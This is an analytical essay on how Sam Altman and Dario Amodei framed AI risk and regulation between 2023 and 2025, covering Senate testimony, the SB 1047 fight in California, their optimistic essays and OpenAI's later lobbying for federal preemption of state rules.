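Altman told Senator Ossoff that the easiest way to set the threshold for a licence was by the amount of computing that went into a model, but that he would prefer a list of dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He told Senator Hirono that he wanted the licence for the approach to AGI, which "may take a long time", and not for what models could do then.

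Senator Blumenthal, the chair, read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, which he called his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was. Altman said he expected better jobs, and described GPT-4, his company's latest model, as "a tool, not a creature". Marcus told the senators that Altman had never said what his worst fear was, and that he doubted it was employment. Altman then replied that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He added that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

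Four months earlier, according to Lovely, Altman had answered a similar question with "lights out for all of us". SecurityWeek reported that he "mostly avoided specifics" in the Senate. That seems fair, although Blumenthal had offered him an easier interpretation of his old warning, and Altman did raise a fairly specific fear, that a model could escape onto the internet. He ended by asking senators to spend time on the dangers of more capable systems. He toned down the warning but did not withdraw it. Marcus, who sat beside him, said Altman's sincerity about those fears was obvious in person.

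Altman also brought the gradualist argument to Congress. When Senator Coons asked how OpenAI decided that a model was safe enough to release, Altman first explained why it released models at all. He said that building a very powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once" would not go well, so people needed contact with AI while it was still weak. OpenAI had also tested GPT-4 for more than six months before release. Marcus wanted something closer to drug regulation, where a company has to show outside scientists that the benefits outweigh the harms before 100 million people get the product. The two men agreed on licences and audits, but Altman saw wide release partly as a way to find dangers, while Marcus wanted to find more of them before release.

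Senator Hawley asked about an open letter from that March, signed by thousands of people including Musk and Marcus, that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but that safety standards were a better approach than a pause of fixed length. Hawley distrusted agencies and proposed letting people sue. Altman asked, "Can't people sue us?" and then agreed that clearer laws would help.

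### An agency like the one for nuclear power, and one sentence about extinction

Altman was blunter outside the Senate. Six days after the hearing, he and two colleagues published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most fields and do as much work as one of the largest corporations. They said the world would probably need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to inspect the most advanced AI projects, require audits and restrict releases. It would concentrate on existential risk and leave countries to decide what an AI could say. They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capability grew each year.

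The three authors wanted no licences or audits for models below "a significant capability threshold". They compared the risks of existing systems, including their own products, to those of other internet technologies. They also argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail. They dismissed the option quickly, even though they had just proposed an international inspectorate that would track computing power and energy use. An agency able to limit the pace of AI development could presumably also halt it, at least for a while.

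On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed, as did Bill Gates and two of the field's most respected scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton had left Google that month to speak freely. Zuckerberg did not sign, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had long dismissed such fears.

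The statement answers only the first of the six coding questions. It names extinction as the problem but gives no cause, culprit, remedy, date or decision-maker. This is why so many people could sign it. An executive who wanted to build AGI first and a professor who wanted the executive to stop could both agree with all of it. The statement is good evidence that the heads of three leading labs were willing to be seen taking extinction seriously, but it is not evidence of what they would give up to prevent it.

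### Amodei's two to three years

Dario Amodei appeared before the same subcommittee on 25 July with Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), he sorted the dangers by how soon they might arrive. Bias, false information and loss of privacy were already present or about to be. Large-scale misuse of science, especially biology, might come in two to three years. AI systems that threatened humanity as a whole were further off and "at least potentially real". He mostly discussed large-scale misuse, because he considered it both severe and close.

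Over six months, Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had studied whether AI could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. They found that existing systems could supply some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, Amodei said there was a substantial risk that in two to three years AI would supply all of them unless developers and governments took precautions, and that many more people would then be able to carry out a large attack.

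The extrapolation depended on how Amodei measured the power of an AI system, which was roughly the number of chips used to train it multiplied by their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. By his account, the number of chips was growing two to five times a year, speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. This gives growth of between nearly sixfold (2 × 1.4 × 2) and twentyfold (5 × 2 × 2) a year, or about 32 to 8,000 times over his two to three years. These are huge increases, but they don't show how much computing it takes to learn a particular laboratory skill. Amodei described the biology results "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. This was sensible, since a full account might have helped an attacker, but the public had to take the central finding on trust.

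Amodei recommended protecting the supply of chips and the models from theft, making new models pass safety tests before release, and paying for research into better tests, since he thought the existing ones were still primitive. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, would oversee the testing. He also warned that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development, and that this may be a necessary outcome". Altman had not gone that far in May, when he said one danger of regulation was that it could slow American industry enough for China to get ahead.

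Amodei himself asked why he was building AI if it was this dangerous. He answered that the benefits would be profound, that if America gave up the technology its adversaries would have it instead, and that the best protections often came from working on powerful AI. The last two reasons would justify almost any careful company continuing its work, however large the danger became.

| Question | Altman, May 2023 | Amodei, July 2023 |
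|---|---|---|
| What is the problem? | "Significant harm", mostly unspecified; election manipulation; future models that escape | Many more people able to carry out a biological attack; later, loss of control |
| What causes it? | Increasingly powerful models, especially if released suddenly | Fast progress that supplies rare expertise to anyone |
| Whom does the speaker hold responsible? | AI companies, along with the people who use their tools | People who misuse AI and developers who are careless |
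| What remedy? | Licences above a threshold, safety tests, outside audits | Secure chips and models, compulsory tests, research on testing |
| How fast will change come? | No date for AGI | Two to three years for biology |
| Who should decide? | A new US agency, with international standards | Congress, with an existing federal agency overseeing tests |

Altman and Amodei differed most clearly on timing. Amodei implied that senators had until about 2026 to act, while Altman gave no deadline. Altman was more willing to say that his own industry might do the harm. Amodei worried mostly about malicious people, though he also wanted companies like his to face strict security rules. Both asked for binding rules and wanted the government to be able to keep a dangerous model off the market.

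### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

The European Union was meanwhile drafting the AI Act, which put its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing. Legislators were debating whether to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk too. In June 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in TIME on documents the magazine had obtained from the European Commission under freedom of information rules. One was a seven-page paper OpenAI had sent to officials in September 2022. In it, the company argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, though people could put it to high-risk uses. It also objected to a proposal to treat AI as high-risk if it produced text or images that people might mistake for human work.

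The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 contained neither provision, though it did include separate, lighter duties for the companies behind such models. OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its comments. The documents show that OpenAI largely got what it wanted, but they don't prove that it caused the change, because other companies wanted similar things.

Altman had also lobbied in person. In May 2023 he said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the threat within days. Lovely adds that Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, was influential in a later, unsuccessful attempt to exclude models like ChatGPT from the Act. That November, Altman said that current models were fine and that heavy regulation was probably unnecessary "even for the next couple of generations".

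OpenAI privately opposed strict rules in Brussels for the models it was selling, while in Washington it publicly asked for strict rules for models that nobody had built yet and said fairly openly that existing ones should be left alone. The two positions did not flatly contradict each other. The Brussels paper also came before ChatGPT, when most legislators had never used such a system. But people who saw the headlines from the Senate probably thought that OpenAI wanted regulation immediately. OpenAI partly fits the earlier pattern of praising regulation while lobbying to weaken it, because the rules it worked to weaken were the ones closest to becoming law.

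### Two objections made at the time

Some critics said that talk of extinction distracted people from harms AI was already causing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues argued this in March 2023 in reply to the letter calling for a pause. They wanted attention on exploited workers, copied data and the concentration of power in a few companies. The editors of Nature wrote in June that doomsday talk let executives dominate the debate over regulation. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can deal with several risks at once and that it would be reckless to ignore either present harms or the risk of extinction. Amodei suggested that the tests he proposed for biological weapons could also cover bias, privacy and false information.

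The two Senate hearings give the critics only modest support. In May, senators asked mostly about jobs, elections, copyright and children, and Altman remarked that they had spent most of the time on current risks. The July hearing did spend "a surprising amount" of time on extinction, according to *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*. Even then, the first question was about the 2024 election, as the US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) shows, and Hawley opened with Google's stake in Anthropic. Extinction talk may still have drawn money and newspaper space away from other problems, but transcripts can't show whether it did.

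A focus on present harms can suit a company too. In May, Montgomery urged senators to hold companies accountable for harm they were already causing. But IBM also wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, and it opposed a new agency for the technology itself. IBM's approach would have left the makers of general-purpose models with fewer duties.

Other critics thought licences would protect the biggest companies. Marcus warned in May that regulatory capture could "keep out the little players", and Hawley said companies usually captured their regulators. In October, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave AI in a few hands, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a similar charge. Hassabis publicly disagreed. Hinton pointed out that he had left Google to speak about the danger, which doesn't fit well with a plot by big technology companies.

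Altman replied in the Senate that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that start-ups and open-source projects should have lighter rules. This answers part of the objection, since a small firm making a modest product would need no licence. But a firm trying to catch up with OpenAI would need one as soon as it came close. If algorithms double in efficiency every year, as Amodei estimated, then after three years a developer needs only an eighth of the computing to build an equally capable model. To keep covering such models, a regulator would have to cut a computing threshold to an eighth of its original level, and the rules would start to cover smaller firms. Altman told Senator Ossoff that the threshold might have to come down for this reason. He also told Senator Booker that having only a few companies at the frontier had some benefits, because there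 would be fewer to watch, which is true but would also suit OpenAI as one of those companies.

As with the tobacco law of 2009, a licence that suited the leading firms could still be better for the public than none. The objection is strongest when the leading firms help design the licence and a weak agency enforces it. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, told the witnesses in May that unless a new agency had enough money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them".

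### What governments did next

As a first step, the White House announced on 21 July 2023 that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had promised to test their models before release and share information about risks. Four days later Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". According to *The need for AGI regulation* (Glenn, 2023), the day after Amodei testified, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to promote safety and good practice. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had started in much the same way.

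On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that went further. Companies had to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, which reflected the kind of fear Amodei had described. But companies did not need permission to train or release a model, and no model publicly known at the time had crossed the general threshold. Because the order was not a law, the next president could cancel it, and Donald Trump did on his first day back in office in January 2025.

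Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether by accident or on purpose. Several labs agreed, again voluntarily, to let governments test new models before release, and Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute. Vice-President Kamala Harris argued in a London speech that present harms could be existential too, giving the example of an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

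In December, European negotiators agreed on the outline of the AI Act. It included duties for the makers of general-purpose models and stricter duties for those making the most powerful ones, which was more than OpenAI had wanted in 2022. Congress did not create the agency or licence Altman had asked for, and he no longer wanted one by the time he [returned to the Senate in 2025](#).

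## 2024: essays about the benefits, and the fight over a California safety bill

In the autumn of 2024, Altman and Amodei each published an essay about how much good AI could do. That summer, their companies had written to California legislators about SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes. The letters are a useful check on the leaders' public statements because the companies had to say whether they would accept a binding rule that could realistically become law.

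### Altman's "The Intelligence Age"

Altman published "The Intelligence Age" on his personal website on 23 September. Losey's *Can AI Really Save the Future?* reprints most of the roughly thousand-word essay between a lawyer's sceptical comments. Altman predicted that everyone would have a team of AI experts and every child a tutor in any subject. He expected a repaired climate, a space colony and "the discovery of all of physics" to come later. He had given senators no date for superintelligence in 2023, but he now wrote that it might arrive "in a few thousand days", or take longer. Three thousand days from publication would be the end of 2032.

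He also wrote that all this would happen "incrementally", though in 2015 he had thought progress might suddenly "go vertical". Most jobs, he wrote, would change "more slowly than most people think". That is compatible with superintelligence arriving soon, but he didn't explain why the two would go together.

Altman gave little space to risk. He wrote that the new age would bring "extremely high-stakes challenges" and would not be "an entirely positive story", but the example he developed was employment, and he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do". He did not try to answer experts who feared that a superintelligent AI could turn on its makers, as Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) pointed out, although he had once shared their fear.

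Altman's most specific warning was that without enough chips and energy, AI would become a scarce resource that people fought wars over and that mostly served the rich. The worry is reasonable, but OpenAI also needed more chips and energy to grow. Axios reported that the company was about to raise around $6 billion at a valuation of roughly $150 billion, which gave him a reason to sound hopeful whether or not he believed every word. In an interview on the day the essay came out, he said that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was a nice aspiration but not a literal statement. Lewis Strauss had used the same phrase about nuclear electricity seventy years earlier.

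### Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace"

Amodei's essay followed in October and was at least ten times as long. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) puts it at about 10,000 words, and EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'* puts it at 14,000. Amodei wrote as a former biologist, with estimates, footnotes and frequent reminders that he could be wrong. He set out to describe a world in which "everything goes right".

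Amodei began *Machines of Loving Grace* by explaining why he and Anthropic had said so little about AI's benefits. They thought they could achieve more by working on risks. He also thought that companies praising their own technology could sound like propagandists and that science-fiction language made people take the subject less seriously, and he disliked leaders who talked like prophets. He was writing about benefits now because he thought most people underestimated them, and because people needed something to fight for. "Fear is one kind of motivator, but it's not enough," he wrote. He repeated this explanation in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay on the risks.

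Amodei was unusually open about his use of emphasis framing, telling readers that he had chosen to stress risk partly for its effect. That doesn't make his earlier warnings insincere, since he also said that risks were the only thing standing between humanity and a good future. But readers of either kind of message should know that he selected what to include.

His central estimate concerned biology, and he reached it roughly as follows:

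1. About one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology.
2. A few people make most of these discoveries, and they could often have made them years earlier, so talent is probably what limits the rate.
3. Powerful AI, which he imagined as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.
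4. Biologists would therefore get the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

He did not go further because cells take time to grow and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. He was open to 1,000 years of progress in 10, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. The average speed is the same, but running more experiments at once does not shorten each round, and a single year leaves room for very few rounds.

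The third step is a guess, and the fourth assumes, as Amodei stated only briefly, that the rest of biology mostly follows from the big discoveries. If those discoveries drove exactly half of progress and nothing else sped up, a tenfold increase in their rate would make biology 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5). Five to ten years would then bring about 28 to 55 years of progress, which would still be extraordinary.

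Amodei was less confident about AI's benefits outside medicine. He hoped that AI would help poor countries catch up, but said that success was not guaranteed. He saw "no strong reason" to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, because it would also improve propaganda and surveillance. He proposed that a coalition of democracies get ahead by developing AI quickly and keeping advanced chips from their adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share AI's benefits with countries that joined. Like Altman's call for more chips, this plan would have suited its author's company, since the democracies would need companies to build their AI.

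| Question | Altman, September 2024 | Amodei, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the problem? | Scarce AI that mainly serves the rich; changes in jobs | Disease, mental illness and poverty; autocrats with powerful AI |
| What causes it? | Too few chips and too little energy | Slow discovery, corruption and weak institutions; better tools for propaganda and surveillance |
| Whom does the speaker hold responsible? | Nobody in particular | Autocrats for repression; AI companies and rich countries for sharing the benefits |
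| What remedy? | Build more infrastructure and make computing cheap | Powerful AI, with democracies in the lead |
| How fast will change come? | Perhaps superintelligence in "a few thousand days", with incremental effects | Powerful AI perhaps by 2026, then 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 |
| Who should decide? | Not stated | Democratic governments, working closely with AI companies |

### Did their jobs make them write this way?

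Barkett, a researcher at Columbia University, argues that the two essays do the same thing in different styles. The argument uses the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, which the scholars Jasanoff and Kim developed to study how governments promoted technologies such as nuclear power. They defined it as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". Such a vision does more than predict. It also makes one future seem natural and gives authority to whoever is building it. Barkett thinks AI companies now produce these visions without being answerable to voters, and finds four rhetorical operations in both essays:

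- Self-exemption, in which the writer rejects the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei criticised grandiose AI leaders before predicting the defeat of most diseases.
- Teleological naturalization, which makes AI look like the next stage of history. Altman went from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age.
- Qualified acknowledgment, in which the writer admits a risk but doesn't let it disturb the hopeful conclusion. Altman raised the loss of jobs and then observed that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter.
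- Implicit indispensability, which makes the company seem necessary without advertising it. Amodei barely mentioned Anthropic, but only a firm like Anthropic could build the AI he described.

Two competing firms with different cultures had good reasons to sound different, so Barkett concludes that they sound alike at least partly because of the position they occupy, and not just because of their leaders' personalities.

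The idea is interesting but the evidence for it is thin. Barkett read two texts without a second coder, whereas Supran and Oreskes had one for a sample of the ExxonMobil documents. A second coder might have questioned several judgements. Barkett's example of self-exemption in Altman's essay is the sentence about high-stakes challenges, which admits a risk but doesn't reject the role of prophet. Barkett also says the phrase "deep learning worked" hides the choices behind AI, but in the next line Altman added that "we dedicated increasing resources to it". Barkett reads Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991" as a promise that AI will make democracy's victory permanent. Amodei called this an optimistic possibility and wrote that the triumph of liberal democracy was "perhaps not even likely".

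There is also a risk that no concession could count against the theory. Altman was brief about obstacles and Amodei discussed them at length, yet Barkett says both absorbed them into an optimistic story. When discussing Amodei's preface, Barkett does suggest a sensible test, which is whether an admission narrows the claims that follow. Amodei's list of what limits intelligence seems to pass, because it is his reason for expecting biology to go ten times faster rather than a hundred, and for being less sure about economics.

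Altman and Amodei held the same jobs in 2023, when their Senate testimony was much darker, so their position alone can't explain the change of tone. The type of text probably explains a good deal, because an essay on the benefits of AI is bound to be hopeful. Axios compared Altman's essay to a manifesto by Marc Andreessen, an investor who runs no frontier lab, so the style isn't confined to the leaders of such labs. The two companies' cultures also aren't entirely separate, since Amodei was a vice president at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic.

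Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may explain some of the similarity, and that the study did not measure how readers responded. Barkett's best point is that neither man mentioned, even to reject it, the possibility of developing AI more slowly or under different institutions. To test the larger claim, several coders would have to compare many texts by people inside and outside the labs, without knowing who wrote them.

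### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the California Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1, according to Bustamante. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the general threshold in Biden's executive order. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill required developers to set up a safety programme before training a model, then assess its risks, subject to an outside audit, before using or releasing it. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would oversee this. The bill also protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were.

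In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. The company agreed that catastrophic risks were serious and that the market gave firms too little reason to manage them. But it thought nobody yet knew the best precautions. Its own safety policy had taken months to write, and staff had still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic wanted companies to publish safety plans and decide for themselves what to put in them. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a company had no plan, failed to carry it out or lied about it, or if catastrophe was imminent. A company whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would share the liability.

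Here Anthropic accepted some responsibility for misuse of its products, which companies in other industries often shifted to their customers. The company argued that courts would not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's plans, but that AI developers should be held responsible for foreseeable misuse because they can train their systems to refuse to help. Liability works poorly for the worst disasters, however, because a company can't pay damages greater than it is worth, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Anthropic was asking California to give up most of its power to act before harm occurred, a year after Amodei had asked Congress to make new models pass safety tests before release.

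Anthropic also asked legislators to abolish the Frontier Model Division, remove criminal penalties, narrow the whistleblower protections and extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. On 15 August Wiener amended the bill, partly in response to Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. He dropped the division and the penalty for perjury. The amended bill still required companies to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophe, send the attorney general a statement of compliance and be able to shut their models down, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. The state could sue companies that didn't comply.

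### Two letters on 21 August

Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and what his company had wanted (Anthropic, 2024). He said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added "we are not certain of this", and he did not ask Newsom to sign it. He expected that serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years, and doubted that Congress would act in time. He still worried that the attorney general could go to court before any harm had occurred.

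The amended bill also suited Anthropic, which already had a safety plan of the required kind and so would have spent less to comply than a rival without one. Mark Zuckerberg's 2021 proposal to Congress had a similar advantage for Facebook. But Anthropic was accepting new legal liability, which it could have avoided by joining the opposition or staying silent.

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely but argued that biological and nuclear dangers were matters of national security, which federal agencies understood better. He also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill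 will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly true, because Kwon objected mainly to the state, rather than the federal government, enforcing the rules.

SB 1047 required no licence, so it was milder than what Altman had asked the Senate for fifteen months earlier. OpenAI could fairly say that Altman had always wanted a federal regulator, but Kwon named three bills in Congress that the company supported, and by his description they would back the federal AI Safety Institute, widen access to research computing and pay for AI education. None of these measures would keep a dangerous model off the market. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that two former OpenAI researchers publicly criticised the company's position.

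Google and Meta also sent Wiener their concerns, and Meta warned that the bill would make California a worse place to develop AI, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Meta's position was consistent, since Zuckerberg had never signed the extinction statement. Google's consistency is harder to judge, because Demis Hassabis had signed the statement but it proposed no remedy.

Elon Musk, by contrast, posted on X in late August that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. The bill would also have applied to his company, xAI, if xAI trained a large enough model. His support was consistent with his 2014 call for government oversight.

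### The veto

The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the changes by 30 to 9. The technology industry lobbied hard against the bill, partly because without a federal law it would have become the national standard in practice (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised it for imposing strict standards on large systems even when people used them for basic tasks. He wanted rules that accounted for how people used a system and were based on evidence of its actual risks.

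The point about small models has some merit, and Biden's order had partly addressed it by setting a lower threshold for biological models. But the gap was a reason to extend the bill's coverage, and the veto left both large and small models without its protections. Newsom's focus on how people use AI is also poorly suited to catastrophic misuse, because a developer cannot know in advance which customer will ask an ordinary chatbot for help with a virus.

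Newsom did not accept OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, and that the state must not wait for a catastrophe. He also appointed experts, including the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, to help design better rules, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Wiener called the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations".

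### Fearing a risk and opposing a bill

Someone could sincerely warn about AI's dangers and still oppose SB 1047 because they thought it would fail or do more harm than good. Several Democratic members of Congress who had no AI company to protect also opposed it. In a letter of 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the amendments but still saw "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design.

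Still, Anthropic's objections to SB 1047 are more informative than some others, because it listed the changes it wanted and moved towards support after getting many of them. A company that accepted the bill's purpose but disliked its details would behave this way, but so might one trying to weaken a bill that looked likely to pass. Anthropic later made its position on the bill less clear. When it endorsed a successor bill, SB 53, in 2025, it said that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued SB 1047, although in August 2024 Amodei had praised the amended version for leaving the details of safety plans up to companies.

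OpenAI objected to regulating catastrophic risk through state law, so no amendment to the California bill could have met its objection. The company was in effect asking people to wait for Congress. Altman's next chance to ask senators for strong federal rules would make it clearer whether OpenAI wanted them or just wanted no state rules.

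## 2025: from licences to light regulation

Donald Trump cancelled Joe Biden's executive order on AI and three days later signed his own, which made American dominance the aim of AI policy. The new order called for an AI Action Plan, and the White House invited companies to comment, according to The Washington Times (2025). Meanwhile, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that anybody could download free and that was nearly as good as the best American ones. DeepSeek's app briefly overtook ChatGPT in the download charts, and politicians in Washington increasingly talked about AI as a race with China.

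In February, governments and companies met in Paris for a successor to Britain's Bletchley summit, renamed the AI Action Summit. Vice-President JD Vance told the audience, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. The company leaders disagreed. The Future of Life Institute quotes Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as saying in Paris that the biggest risk "could be missing out". Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted more urgency, because he thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

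### OpenAI's offer to the White House

On 13 March OpenAI (2025) sent the White House its proposals for the plan. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, asked for federal preemption of some state laws as part of an exchange:

1. AI companies would volunteer to work with a single office overseen by the Commerce Department, perhaps a redesigned AI Safety Institute.
2. The government would learn about the companies' newest models and their risks, and could test them on secure federal premises.
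3. In return, the companies would get classified information about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models.

A footnote acknowledged that only Congress could override the states.

Lehane's example of an unwelcome state law was SB 1047, a bill Gavin Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. Lehane also wrote that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year. That figure overstates the problem. States were considering measures on subjects ranging from deepfakes to bias (Insurance Journal, 2025), and preemption limited to frontier model security would not have affected most of them. Many bills also never become law.

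In 2023 Altman had asked for federal licensing. OpenAI was now asking the government to replace binding state rules with a voluntary federal arrangement, so a company that joined might face no binding rules on catastrophic risk. Lehane still listed cyber attacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the risks that companies and government should work on together.

His main argument was that state laws helped China, because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He cited DeepSeek as evidence that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". The argument has some merit, since a state can hardly police a model that people download from abroad, but the same objection applies to a federal safety law, including the licence Altman had wanted. Google made a similar request, asking the government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of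 state-level rules" on frontier AI, according to TechTarget.

### Altman's two hearings

On 8 May Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted Congress to regulate AI as lightly as it had the early internet. The other witnesses were Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator of the data centre company CoreWeave, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Fortune (2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential, and Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the session a "notable shift in posture" for leaders such as Altman. *Winning the AI Race* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), the hearing record, supports this, though Altman's answers were less sweeping than some summaries suggest.

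| Subject | Altman, May 2023 | Altman, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | A licence for the most capable models, which an agency could withdraw | "Disastrous", if heavy-handed and European in style |
| Standards | Government safety standards, with independent audits | Industry should work them out first, and government can then adopt them |
| State laws | Proposed a federal agency | Fifty sets of rules would be "quite bad" |
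| China | A reason for American leadership and for international controls | A close rival, and a reason to move quickly |
| Arrival of AGI | "May take a long time" | Before Trump leaves office |

Altman said "disastrous" in answer to a loaded question from Cruz, who asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and create a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process". Someone who favoured a light licence could have given the same answer. The Future of Life Institute left out Cruz's wording when it summarised Altman as calling a requirement for government approval disastrous. Still, Altman didn't mention that he had once asked for a form of prior approval, or say which form he would still accept. His explanation was mostly about access to training data, data centres and chips, which a safety licence need not restrict.

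Cruz had introduced the question by saying that SB 1047 was "overwhelmingly defeated" and would have set up something like a motor vehicle office for registering AI models. None of the witnesses corrected him, although the California legislature had passed the bill by large majorities and the bill required no licence.

Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, then said that nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval either, and asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no. He thought some policy was good, but "as I have learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid of it going too far. This was the closest he came to explaining why he had changed his mind. His best example was that Europeans often got OpenAI's new products months late because of the approval process. The delay is a real disadvantage for users, but Altman didn't compare it with any benefit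 to safety.

Senator Maria Cantwell asked each witness whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set standards. The other three said yes, but Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." He worried that a bad standard, set too early, would hold the industry back. Anthropic had made much the same point about safety plans in 2024, and it's a reasonable worry while the tests are still primitive. Altman also said that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process, but he was answering a question about voluntary testing. In 2023 he had wanted audits to be a condition of a licence.

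Cruz asked Altman about a ten-year "learning period" in which states would not issue comprehensive AI rules, or some other form of federal preemption. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but that a single federal approach with a light touch "sounds great to me". He therefore supported preemption without clearly endorsing a ten-year ban on state rules.

Altman talked about China very differently in the two hearings. In 2023, according to the US Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Senator Graham said that no world organisation would work unless it dealt with China, and Altman agreed that the world needed some set of controls with global effect. In 2025 Altman wanted as much of the world as possible to use American chips, models and products. But he called DeepSeek "not a huge deal", a milder assessment than the one in OpenAI's letter two months earlier.

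Altman wrote in his prepared statement that OpenAI was now confident of reaching AGI during Trump's time in office, that is, by January 2029. In 2023 he had wanted licences for systems approaching AGI, not for the models of the day. If AGI was less than four years away, his own reasoning made a licensing agency more urgent. He could have argued that safety methods had improved, or that Chinese competition now mattered more than the protection licences would give. He spoke proudly of OpenAI's safety record and often about competition, but he never weighed either against his earlier proposal.

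In 2023 Altman had told Senator Hawley that AI's power to manipulate and persuade people was among his greatest concerns, and that some regulation would be "quite wise". When Senator Roger Wicker asked in 2025 whether governments should ban superhuman persuasion by AI, Altman did not say yes or no. He replied in writing that OpenAI's tools supported freedom and had robust guardrails, and that the company designed its models not to have an agenda. Schatz asked whether OpenAI still kept the voluntary commitments it had made to the Biden White House, and Altman wrote that it "continues to prioritize" safe and transparent development. Asked about similar promises made in Seoul in 2024, he wrote plainly that OpenAI remained committed to them. Perhaps he was only being tactful about the previous president, but his answer to Schatz leaves it unclear whether the White House commitments still held.

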